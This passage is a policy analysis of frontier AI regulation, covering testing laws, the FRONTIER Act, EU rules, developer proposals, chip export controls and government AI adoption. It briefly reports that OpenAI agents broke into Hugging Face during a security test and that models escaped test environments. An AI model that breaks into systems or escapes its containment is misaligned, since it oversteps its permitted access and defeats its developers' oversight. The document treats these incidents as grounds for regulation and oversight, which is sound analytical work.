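3. A developer can ask whether a model it is building qualifies.
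4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get it.
5. The government and the developer choose those partners together.

Some accounts, such as JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026), described the 30 days as coming before public release, but the order counts them from the release to trusted partners, which could be earlier. Every step is voluntary for the developer, who could still release a model that got the worst possible result. The order rules out any compulsory licence and does not cover biological weapons, loss of control or automated research.

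### Disclosure laws in three states

Under California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, developers assess their own models, publish a document explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and report serious incidents. None of the three laws provides for government testing. New York requires incident reports within 72 hours. California and Illinois normally allow 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

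Legislators in California and New York also considered requiring developers to hire outside evaluators, but dropped the requirement before their bills became law. Illinois kept it. In 2024, California's governor had vetoed a much stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. None of the later state laws includes that requirement.

The California and New York laws apply to developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million and a model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (FLOP). CSIS reports that in May 2026 Epoch AI was tracking only three models above that level: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. The list may be incomplete because it depends on estimates of how much compute companies used. It did not include Mythos, the model that alarmed the White House, and outsiders can't easily tell which developers the laws cover.

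### Bills in Congress

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. Semafor reported that the draft combined safety audits with a three-year ban on state laws about model development, and included a section on reporting layoffs. Some Democrats supported it, but the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

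Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers of developer, each with all the duties of the tier below:

| Tier | Revenue and AI spending over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum, but a model above 10^26 FLOP | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents |
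| Large | Revenue above $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion | Publish a safety framework; pay for a yearly audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion | Hire a licensed verification organisation |

The auditor checks whether the company follows its own safety framework, and the verifier judges whether the framework and the company's precautions are adequate. Under the bill, precautions are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard could permit very large risks. A model with a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster has an expected cost of $10 billion, so it would pass if the verifier expected benefits of $11 billion.

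Under the bill, a verifier who finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then restrict the model for 45 days on a preliminary finding or 90 days on a final one, and could renew a final order only with a new finding. These orders could also stop a company from developing a model or using it internally, which matters if the model might escape its developer's control before release. The bill's list of catastrophic risks does not include automated research, so a model's ability to speed up research would not be enough to justify an order.

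LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. In September, McDaniel's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) reported that lawmakers had become more willing to regulate AI but might take a while to do so. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) noted that President Trump was still opposed.

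A second bipartisan group has since published an outline of a rival bill, the SAFE AI Act, which also includes emergency powers to stop dangerous models. Its sponsors are still seeking comments on the text, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

### Binding rules in the European Union

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose AI on developers of models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American figure. The European AI Office can also extend these duties to a smaller model that it considers dangerous enough. Developers must evaluate their models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and attack. The Act covers more risks than the American laws, including large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental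 rights.

A voluntary code of practice describes how developers can comply. Companies that sign it agree to use outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or they can't find anyone suitably qualified. The second exception could become common because there are few evaluators.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. For a company with revenue of $65 billion a year, as Anthropic had by late summer, the maximum fine is almost $2 billion. The FRONTIER Act's ordinary penalty is at most $1 million per violation per day, while such a company takes in about $178 million a day. Ignoring one of the Commerce Secretary's emergency orders would carry a fine of up to $10 million a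 day, and deliberately ignoring one would be a crime.

In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security test. In November California sued OpenAI over the break-in, according to the Los Angeles Times. Reuters reported on 4 December that the European Commission plans formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both disclosed escapes from test environments. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in the autumn because the model did not meet the company's alignment standards in its own testing.

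The investigations may show how far the EU's powers extend. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the Commission has much less power over a model before release than after.

### Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework

Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework* in June alongside Amodei's essay. The framework would apply to developers that meet both of these conditions:

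- They develop models that take more than 10^25 FLOP to train.
- They either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

Each developer would test its own models for the four dangers and publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses risks and decides what to release. It would also publish a "system card" with the test results whenever it released a model that was materially more capable than its earlier ones or had materially weaker safeguards.

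At least every six months, a risk report would assess all the models the developer sells, along with any substantially riskier ones that only its staff use. Anthropic acknowledges that reports may need to be more frequent if progress accelerates. METR's estimate suggests that progress has already accelerated to 1.9 times its old pace, at which six months would bring about as much progress as eleven months used to.

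Anthropic's framework would give developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, so developers might not have to report a model that escaped without hurting anyone, unless it had also deceived its developer in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. They would have to report the escape under the FRONTIER Act, whose definition doesn't require loss of control to cause death or injury.

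Within six months of the law's passage, developers would also have to start working with an independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, have access to the most capable models and question the company. It would then state in a published review whether it agreed with the company's conclusions and whether the redactions were justified. METR already does something similar for Anthropic voluntarily.

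Anthropic is least definite about how to block a dangerous model. It offers policymakers several options and suggests they could start with a lighter version. In the main one, a government agency reviews the published documents and can act if

- a required document or evaluation is missing,
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest,
- the evaluator had too little time or access, or
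- the company or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe even with the safeguards in place.

The agency could then fine the developer, forbid it to release further models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use.

The framework's review requirement is weaker than the comparison with aircraft in Amodei's essay suggests. A new aircraft can't carry passengers until a regulator has certified it. Under the framework, an evaluator reviews the company's latest risk report, so a company could apparently release a new model between reviews with only the company's own system card. The ban on further releases would then apply to the company's next model.

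### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI published its proposal on 2 June, the same day as the executive order. A year earlier it had asked for purely voluntary testing, but the new proposal called for CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release, once the centre had enough staff and equipment. Developers would publish CAISI's findings, explain how they had responded, and hire an outside auditor every year.

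CAISI could recommend changes but could not stop a release. If it missed the legal deadline for finishing an evaluation, the company could release the model without penalty. Khan's main criticism is that the requirement would be weakest when CAISI had the most evaluations to do. She proposes either funding CAISI according to the number of models it has to evaluate or giving it a limited extension when it runs late.

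OpenAI's design avoids giving one official the power to decide which models people may use, and publishing a bad result could put a lot of pressure on a company. But bad publicity and lawsuits are not enough for the worst risks, because they cannot undo a catastrophe.

### Preemption

OpenAI and Anthropic disagree most about state laws. OpenAI wants Congress to base a federal system on the California, New York and Illinois laws and then override state laws on the same risks. Anthropic thinks Congress should not override state laws unless it passes a law at least as strong as the strongest measures in Anthropic's framework. Even then, the federal law would override only state rules on the same specific functions, such as testing for catastrophic risks, and complying with the federal law would not protect a company from lawsuits.

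State AI laws are fairly uniform so far. CSIS found that they have the same basic requirements, and California and New York even use the same thresholds. The usual argument for preemption, that developers can't follow fifty different sets of rules, is therefore more persuasive as a prediction that states will diverge later. Representative Scott Peters, who supports the FRONTIER Act, prefers its uniform standards to a state-by-state patchwork, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte.

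Khan worries more about timing. Congress can cancel state laws in a day, but CAISI would need years to develop tests and help create a supply of auditors. The FRONTIER Act would give large developers up to a year after passage to publish a framework and arrange their first audit. If preemption took effect immediately and applied to existing state laws, developers could have no state or federal duties of this kind during that time. Congress could prevent this by keeping state laws in force until the federal duties begin.

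The FRONTIER Act's preemption is narrower than the June draft's. It covers transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting, and leaves states free to regulate how people use AI. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, called the bill "the strongest ai safety proposal to date", in a statement published by Capitol Releases. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors would go further and let states adopt stronger protections than the federal ones.

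It is debatable whether the FRONTIER Act would meet Anthropic's condition for preemption. The bill includes a firmer power to stop a model, but its compute threshold is ten times higher, and it would require only very large developers to have a verifier judge their safety measures.

### One developer under each set of rules

A hypothetical company has trained a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP. Over the last three years, its revenue was $50 million, $150 million and $300 million, and it spent $400 million, $800 million and $1.2 billion on AI development. It then trains the model further with another 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which brings the total to 1.1 × 10^26.

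| Rules | Before the extra training | After it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Strictest duties | Strictest duties |
| Anthropic's framework | Applies | Applies |
| California and New York laws | Do not apply | Do not apply |
| FRONTIER Act | Does not apply | Applies, in the "large" tier |

Anthropic's framework applies because of the company's spending. The company's $300 million in revenue is too low to meet the framework's threshold on its own. That revenue is also too low for the state laws to apply, even after the extra training. OpenAI's blueprint can't be included in the table because it sets no threshold.

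The extra training brings the company under the FRONTIER Act, because the bill adds later training to the original run. The company's three-year totals are $500 million in revenue and $2.4 billion in spending, so it needs a yearly audit but not a verifier. If its revenue and spending both tripled every year, its three-year revenue would pass $5 billion a little over two years later, and it would then need a verifier. Until then, nobody outside the company would have to judge whether its precautions were good enough.

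### Finding independent evaluators

Every proposal that includes outside checks needs more qualified evaluators than there are now. Khan thinks the government could do the work itself, because there are only about five leading developers. Private assessors make sense when a government has thousands of products to check. Government testers could also more easily use classified information about weapons. The main difficulty would be hiring, because experts can earn far more at AI companies. The June draft implied a budget for CAISI of roughly $100 million a year.

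Private evaluators have a reason to be lenient if the company they assess chooses and pays them. Anthropic calls this problem "evaluator shopping". It suggests that agencies rate evaluators on the rigour of their reasoning and assign the best ones to companies at random, at least when the stakes are high. An industry fund could pay them.

The FRONTIER Act would let companies choose their verifier but make leniency risky. A verifier could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the company failed to carry out. This gives verifiers a reason to report problems, but the penalty comes only after someone else has discovered the failure. Random assignment seems the better safeguard because it removes the verifier's reason to please the company. With only a few qualified evaluators,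 however, the pool to draw from would be small.

Access and time also limit what an evaluator can find. METR had eleven weeks at Anthropic but could not determine how much of the acceleration AI had caused. Under the executive order, the government gets at most 30 days with a model before it goes to other partners. That might be enough to run a prepared set of hacking tests, but probably not to investigate an unexpected result.

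### Thresholds and smaller companies

A compute threshold is easy to apply, but it goes out of date as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given level of ability halved every year, a model as capable as one trained with 10^26 FLOP today would need only 10^25 in a little over three years. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would then not cover it. The bill instructs officials to take better algorithms into account when they review the threshold, but it only allows them to raise it. To keep such models covered, they would also need the power to lower it.

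Dollar thresholds can also miss dangerous models. A small company that built one cheaply would be exempt from both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's framework. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly trained its R1 model for about $6 million, although the full cost was probably much higher. One of the sponsors' main arguments for the FRONTIER Act is that its threshold spares start-ups the cost of compliance. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, however, he warned that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

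The EU can deal with this problem by designating smaller models, and the executive order avoids it by measuring hacking ability directly. Anthropic also suggests eventually moving to a threshold based on abilities. The drawback is that many harmless models would need at least a short test to find out whether the rules apply to them.

Companies above the thresholds should be able to afford the evaluator's fee. METR's assessment took about six person-months of work, a tiny expense for a company that spends $1 billion a year on AI. Delays could cost much more, especially for a newcomer with only one model to sell. Khan compares compulsory evaluation to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it catches up with the leaders.

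### Political misuse

Officials who can block a model could use that power to punish a company they dislike, or approve a favoured company's model too readily. Anthropic proposes several protections against this. The agency might have to ask a court to impose a penalty, and it would have to treat equally capable models alike. It could also be limited to the four violations listed above, so that it could not act on its own opinion of the risk.

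The last protection has a serious drawback. If government testers discovered a danger that both the company and its evaluator had missed, the agency could not act on it unless it found another violation. The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary issue an order based on the government's own finding, but the Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing if the developer asked for one, and Congress would receive a copy. This is probably the better compromise, since the orders also expire.

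The government can already restrict models without a testing law. On 12 June, ten days after the executive order ruled out compulsory licensing, the government used export controls to block anyone who was not a US citizen from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. A law with published criteria might therefore leave officials less room for arbitrary decisions. The FRONTIER Act would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, but they could still restrict it by giving a different reason, such as foreign access to sensitive technology.

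### Does testing depend on an early date?

Testing whether AI models can help with cyberattacks is useful regardless of when AGI arrives, because Mythos can already find serious weaknesses in software. Testing whether models can help people make biological weapons is also useful regardless of that date, if current models can already give meaningful help.

The urgency of tests for automated research depends much more on when AI can replace human researchers. If that won't happen until the 2040s, there is time to develop good tests and little harm in starting late. If Lifland and colleagues are right that it will probably happen in 2027, a new law is likely to be too slow. If Congress passed something like the FRONTIER Act in mid-2027, officials would have until about the end of the year to write the rules for licensing verifiers, and large developers would not need their first audit until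 mid-2028.

The Secretary could use the emergency powers without waiting for those rules, but would need evidence that automated research was about to lead to one of the harms listed in the bill, such as a model escaping its developer's control. That evidence would have to come from tests that do not yet exist or from the companies' own records. Adding automated research to CAISI's existing agreements would be quicker than waiting for a law, but it would work only as long as the companies cooperated.

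## Export controls on chips and protection of model weights

The American company Nvidia designs most of the chips that train and run leading AI models, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan. Since October 2022 the US government has required a licence to export the most powerful chips to China, to limit how much compute Chinese developers have. The requirement covers chips that never pass through the United States, because making them takes American technology. In 2025 Anthropic wanted stricter limits to delay China's access to powerful AI.

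### Which chips need a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, rates chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the number of trillions of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 does about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The main threshold for needing a licence is 4,800, though a chip that packs its performance into a small area can need one at a lower score. To apply for a licence, the exporter tells BIS who will use the chips and for what, and BIS can approve the sale, attach conditions or refuse.

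The H20, which Nvidia introduced in 2024 for sale to China, has a TPP of only about 2,400, but it reads its memory about a fifth faster than the H100. Faster memory helps considerably in running models, because the chip has to read the model's weights again for roughly every word it generates, and a chip with slow memory is idle much of the time.

Anthropic argued that running models had also become part of training them. Reinforcement learning takes huge numbers of practice attempts, and the H20 is good at producing these even though it is worse than the H100 at the initial training. Chips for running models would matter even more if AI took over research, because their supply would limit how many AI systems a company could have doing research at once.

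### How fewer chips become a delay

Suppose one country has k times as much compute as another, and effective compute in both grows by a factor of g each year. The country with less compute reaches the leader's present level after

delay in years = log k ÷ log g

| Leader's advantage in compute | Delay if effective compute grows 4x a year | Delay if it grows 12x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 6 months | 3 months |
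| 5x | 14 months | 8 months |
| 10x | 20 months | 11 months |

The middle column assumes that only compute grows. The right-hand column also assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient every year, so it applies if the country that is behind improves its algorithms as fast as the leader does.

Halving a rival's compute therefore adds only three to six months to the delay. For the same reason, smuggling that gave the rival 10% more compute would shorten the delay by only two to four weeks. However, the model treats each country as a single developer, and a government could shorten the delay by giving most of its chips to one company.

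### What happened to Anthropic's requests

In 2025 Anthropic asked the government to

- control the H20,
- make countries with a high risk of smuggling sign an agreement before they could host data centres with more than 50,000 American chips,
- reduce the 1,700 H100s that a buyer in many countries would have been able to order without a licence,
- give BIS more money for enforcement,
- restrict exports of certain model weights.

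The government required a licence for the H20 in April 2025, but three months later it decided to grant them. It later agreed to allow sales of the H200, whose TPP is more than six times the H20's, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi and months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, describes the arrangement. Since January 2026 officials have considered applications one by one, and they have approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The chips pass through the United States on their way to China so that the government can collect a 25% tariff.

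Beijing then held up most of the imports. Reuters reported in early November that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland, although several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. At the H100 price implied by Anthropic's figures, about $23,500, the chips in Hong Kong would be worth $14 billion. That is almost six times the $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China that Nvidia reported for the quarter ending 25 October, so either the stock had been building up for a long time or the estimate is too high. On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped these shipments. She did not explain why or say whether they would resume.

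The requests about agreements and the 1,700-chip exemption both concerned provisions of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. The rule would have created a worldwide licensing system that treated groups of countries differently. Anthropic liked its provision for agreements between governments, which would have required a country to match American export controls, take measures against smuggling and stop its companies from working with the Chinese military. But Anthropic thought the exemption for small orders was too generous. An order of 1,700 H100s cost about $40 million and did not count towards a country's cap, so thirty buyers could have ordered 51,000 chips without any review.

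The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, after protests from industry and allied governments. BIS formally repealed most of it in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The repeal removed both the exemption and the framework for agreements.

The repeal also removed the rule's control on exporting model weights. Officials can still restrict individual models, as they did with Mythos and Fable in June, but those restrictions were not a standing policy.

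### Enforcement and the Megaspeed case

More money for BIS probably would not have solved its main problem. In 2024 its parent, the Commerce Department, began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company it suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives the government's account of what followed. In May 2025 the department asked Nvidia for its sales records. In June Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American agents visited the company with Singapore's police. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

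Megaspeed's assets grew 90-fold in 2024, to almost $3 billion, according to Tatlow (2026) in *The Nvidia 'spy' was real, but China export controls are realer*. The company denies wrongdoing. The United States had blacklisted it by late November 2026, according to a report by The Verge quoted in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026).

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict sales to Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China. If that is right, the delay was a diplomatic decision, and more inspectors would not have prevented it.

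### Rented chips

A Chinese company can use a chip without importing it by renting time on one in a foreign data centre. Controls on physical exports did not prevent this. Megaspeed's business, for example, was providing computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia.

BIS closed much of this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The announcement by BIS (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which is unusual for a regulation that BIS issues. It has two main parts:

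- An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that they will go to a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under a US arms embargo.
- Advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil need a licence whatever their use, unless the buyer is an American company or its subsidiary.

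Data centres that already provided that much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

Twelve million TPP is about 760 H100s. The limit applies to each data centre, or to a group of linked ones, so a Chinese company might still rent 700 H100s at each of 50 separate sites, or 35,000 in total. Training one large model across these sites would be very difficult, but running a finished model would be much easier, and generating practice attempts for reinforcement learning might be too. BIS treats sites as linked if they share resources, balance their workloads and copy data as a unified whole, and could close this gap by reading that definition broadly. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January.

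Nvidia appears to have gone further than the rule requires. The Financial Times reported that the company had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Shipping AI Servers To Four Southeast Asian Nations* (2026), which carries an AFP account of the report, says it was unclear whether the halt was temporary. Gupta (2026) reports in *Nvidia halts chip shipments to four Southeast Asian countries* that Dell and Supermicro, which build Nvidia's chips into servers, told customers that Nvidia would not let their orders ship.

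Nvidia had reasons to be cautious that month. Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November after scrutiny of his ties to Alice Huang, a businesswoman who used to lead Megaspeed, and the board reinstated him eleven days later. In between, the board set up a committee to oversee export controls, according to *Jensen Huang is back for Nvidia—and for US national security* (Tatlow, 2026). A company in that position might stop all sales to a region until its lawyers had worked out which were legal.

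### Banned chips in Shanghai

Huang once said that Nvidia's largest systems were too big to smuggle. A GB300 rack holds 72 of the company's Blackwell Ultra chips, is two metres tall and can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms. The United States has never allowed Blackwell chips to go to China without a licence, and Trump has said he does not want them there for now.

Bloomberg nevertheless found one of these racks in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang and Megaspeed (The Business Times, *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang*, 2026). A Chinese company, Shanghai Shuoyao, had offered the rack as collateral for a 96 million yuan ($14 million) loan, and the bank's filings included the rack's serial number. Another company had described a server with Blackwell chips at the same site when it borrowed 90 million yuan in late 2025. Bloomberg traced the rack to the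 manufacturer Gigabyte (Stan, *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site*, 2026). Shuoyao said its ties to Megaspeed were "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation".

This is good evidence that large systems can reach China, and that the owners felt safe enough to list one in a loan application. It is weak evidence of the total, because 72 chips are far too few to train a frontier model. The think tank CNAS estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide mainly because people outside the trade know so little about it.

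The middle estimate is less than a quarter of the 600,000 licensed H200s that Reuters reported were in Hong Kong. China's own production was also much smaller in 2025. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. If these figures are roughly right, China's supply in 2026 depended most on Washington's decision to allow H200 sales and Beijing's decision to hold the chips back.

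### Evidence that the controls slow China

At the start of 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models had been an average of seven months behind the best American ones since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. In 2025 it estimated that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the large AI clusters it knew of, and China about 15%. In the table above, a fivefold advantage corresponds to a delay of 8 to 14 months, slightly more than the gap Epoch AI measured.

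The real gap might be shorter for at least two reasons. The 15% figure leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Chinese developers also use distillation, training a model on the answers of a better one. *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), a Reuters story in the Deccan Chronicle, says this practice is spreading and could undercut the chip controls.

A seven-month gap doesn't show how large the gap would have been without controls, since American companies also have more money and started earlier. Chinese developers' expectations about losing access to chips are more direct evidence. Moonshot, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, usually puts out a major release every six months. It expects to need 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese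 AI model development* (2026), another Reuters story. Its rival Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, but the new rule could delay it until early 2027 or later, Faisal (2026) reports in *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models*.

This suggests that the controls will considerably affect some companies if the November rule holds, but that they were less effective before, since Moonshot was training its models mainly on rented foreign chips. Anthropic told the White House in March 2025 that the controls had already prevented significant advances by America's rivals, which now looks overstated.

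Chip controls are only one cause of the new delays. American developers began to block distillation around the same time, and The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes both as putting pressure on Chinese companies. The forecasts about Moonshot and Z.AI came from anonymous sources within days of the rule, before anyone knew how many licences BIS would grant.

### How stolen weights would undo the controls

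Chip controls make it harder to train a model, but someone who steals a model's weights doesn't need to train it. Copying weights is also easier than moving a 1,500-kilogram rack of chips. GLM-5.5 has roughly three trillion weights. At one byte per weight, a model of that size would fit on a three-terabyte drive or take about three days to send over a 100-megabit-per-second internet connection.

The thief would still need chips to run the model. A country with few of them could serve fewer users or run fewer AI agents, which is another reason to control chips like the H20. If American developers kept improving their models at the usual pace, a single theft would close the gap for only some months. But a model that could do AI research would help the thief build the next one, so a theft in 2027 could do lasting damage if Lifland and colleagues are right about the superhuman AI researcher.

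Anthropic's proposals for preventing theft were mostly about information and standards:

- channels, some of them classified, through which developers and intelligence agencies can warn each other about threats;
- faster security clearances for people at AI companies;
- government standards for the digital and physical security of the data centres that train and run models;
- technical standards for confidential computing, which keeps weights encrypted even while a chip is using them;
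- purchasing rules that reward developers with better security;
- a study of the security that highly autonomous models may need.

None of these would force a company to protect its weights. Developers already have a strong commercial reason to do so, but they would not bear all the harm from a theft, because some of it would fall on national security. The United States could require protection against theft, as the EU's AI Act does for the largest models, and Mythos's hacking abilities strengthen the case for doing so.

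Better security would not stop distillation, which needs only the model's answers. A developer can look for suspicious customers and cut them off, but it can't sell the product without giving people those answers.

### Nvidia, Beijing and the chip hawks

Huang's main argument is that selling chips to China keeps it dependent on American technology, as The National's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to South-East Asia amid US crackdown* (2026) summarises it. Chinese programmers who write software for Nvidia's chips will find it harder to switch to Huawei's. In April he called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Nvidia also wants the revenue, which came to $2.4 billion in one quarter while Beijing was restricting imports.

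The chips in Hong Kong count against this argument. China's government had the chance to buy and mostly declined, because it wants to reduce its dependence on foreign suppliers. It might have been less determined if the United States had never imposed controls, but resuming sales has not changed its mind. Controls may therefore now do less to encourage a Chinese chip industry than critics fear, since Beijing is building one either way.

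Supporters of controls argue that Nvidia can sell the chips elsewhere. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, wants Congress to put export controls into the annual defence bill. The House has passed a bill on remote access to chips. Senators have proposed letting Congress review licences for sales to China, tracking where chips go, and pressing the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on selling equipment to Chinese chipmakers. The equipment limits may matter most in the long run, because they affect how soon China can do without Nvidia.

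### When a lead is worth having

A lead of seven months is worth more if AGI is close. The leader could use the time to test a dangerous model more carefully, or use the lead to bargain with China over slowing down. Seven months also represents more progress when AI is advancing quickly. And if AI improved itself rapidly, the country that started first might pull further ahead.

The drawbacks of export controls come later. Suppose that controls hold China back until 2031 but cause it to become self-sufficient in chips that year instead of in 2035. The controls would then have succeeded if AGI arrived by the end of 2031. The chance of that is about 8% on the expert panel's dates, using the same rough 1.5% a year as before, and at least 35–65% on the AI Futures Project's. If AGI came after 2035, the United States would have given up years of sales and the ability to restrict China's chips when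 it most wanted to.

Someone who accepts the panel's dates could still support controls to keep advanced AI from the Chinese military or from hackers, since neither reason depends on AGI. But these reasons support limits on the best chips more than a worldwide effort to slow every Chinese developer.

A very early date also weakens the case for new export controls, because chips last for years. The H200s that Chinese companies received in 2026 will still be running in 2027, and no rule can take them back. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives that year, the chips already in China will matter more than most laws Congress could pass. Cutting off access to rented computing power, however, takes effect within months.

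American export policy has changed direction too often to serve either short or long AGI timelines well. Someone who expected AGI by 2028 would not have licensed H200s for sale to China in 2026, while someone who expected it in 2050 would have tried to remain a reliable supplier. The United States threatened to cut China off but kept selling, which gave China a reason to build its own chip industry and some chips to use in the meantime.

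## Adoption of AI by government agencies

In 2025 Anthropic asked the White House to put AI into almost every federal office to improve public services and strengthen national security. Another argument for adoption, which the submission does not make, is that officials who use AI every day should understand it better by the time they have to regulate it or deal with an emergency.

How much officials learn about AI by using it depends on what they use it for. An official who summarises memos with a chatbot learns what sort of mistakes it makes, but not whether it could help someone build a biological weapon. Staff who choose and test AI systems for an agency would learn much more.

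### The 2025 proposal

Anthropic proposed that the government should

1. list every task in which federal employees process text, images, audio or video;
2. add a suitable AI system to each task, so that in effect every employee has an AI assistant;
3. have the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) work with Congress to remove shortages of money and obstacles to purchasing, and put substantial AI purchases in the president's budget;
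4. remove other rules and procedures that slow agencies down, while defence and intelligence officials recommend changes to the federal purchasing regulations;
5. pick out the largest civilian programmes where the public would benefit most, such as tax processing, veterans' health care and the backlogs at the Social Security Administration.

Almost every desk job involves text, so the list in the first step would cover most of the government's office work. Anthropic expected that drawing it up would show what was stopping agencies from using AI, but it would not show which tasks keep the public waiting. Suppose a veteran waits three months for a decision, and staff spend four hours of that time reading the file. If the rest of the wait is for a medical examination, an AI that halves the reading time saves two hours, too little for the veteran to notice. If the rest of the wait is for someone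 to start reading the file, the same AI could shorten the queue a great deal. It would therefore probably be better to start with the last step.

### What the US government did

The AI Action Plan recommended that agencies give all employees whose work could benefit access to frontier language models, along with training. In rules issued in April 2025, OMB had already told agencies to avoid depending on one seller and to take extra precautions with "high-impact" uses, such as decisions about benefits.

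The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for other agencies, then tried to write standard terms for buying AI. Its March 2026 draft would have given agencies an irrevocable licence to use a product for "any lawful Government purpose", whatever the seller's normal terms, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026). The draft also required "ideological neutrality". Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026) adds that it limited contractors to "American AI Systems" and prohibited components that foreign entities had developed or controlled.

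GSA revised the draft, but Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still objected in August that it might exclude open-source AI (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The agency issued the clause on 1 October without waiting for formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The clause included some of the changes industry had requested. Its start date was 19 October (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). GSA went from draft to clause in about seven months, which is quick for a purchasing rule. If METR's time horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it nearly quadrupled in that time.

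Britain's January 2025 plan was more selective than Anthropic's proposal. Departments were to "scan, pilot, scale", meaning they would look for promising uses, test them and expand the ones that worked.

### Trials of AI assistants

In late 2024 Britain's Government Digital Service gave 20,000 civil servants Microsoft's Copilot assistant for three months and asked them how much time it saved. They reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 6% of a working day. In a Pennsylvania pilot, 175 state employees reported saving 95 minutes on each day they used ChatGPT.

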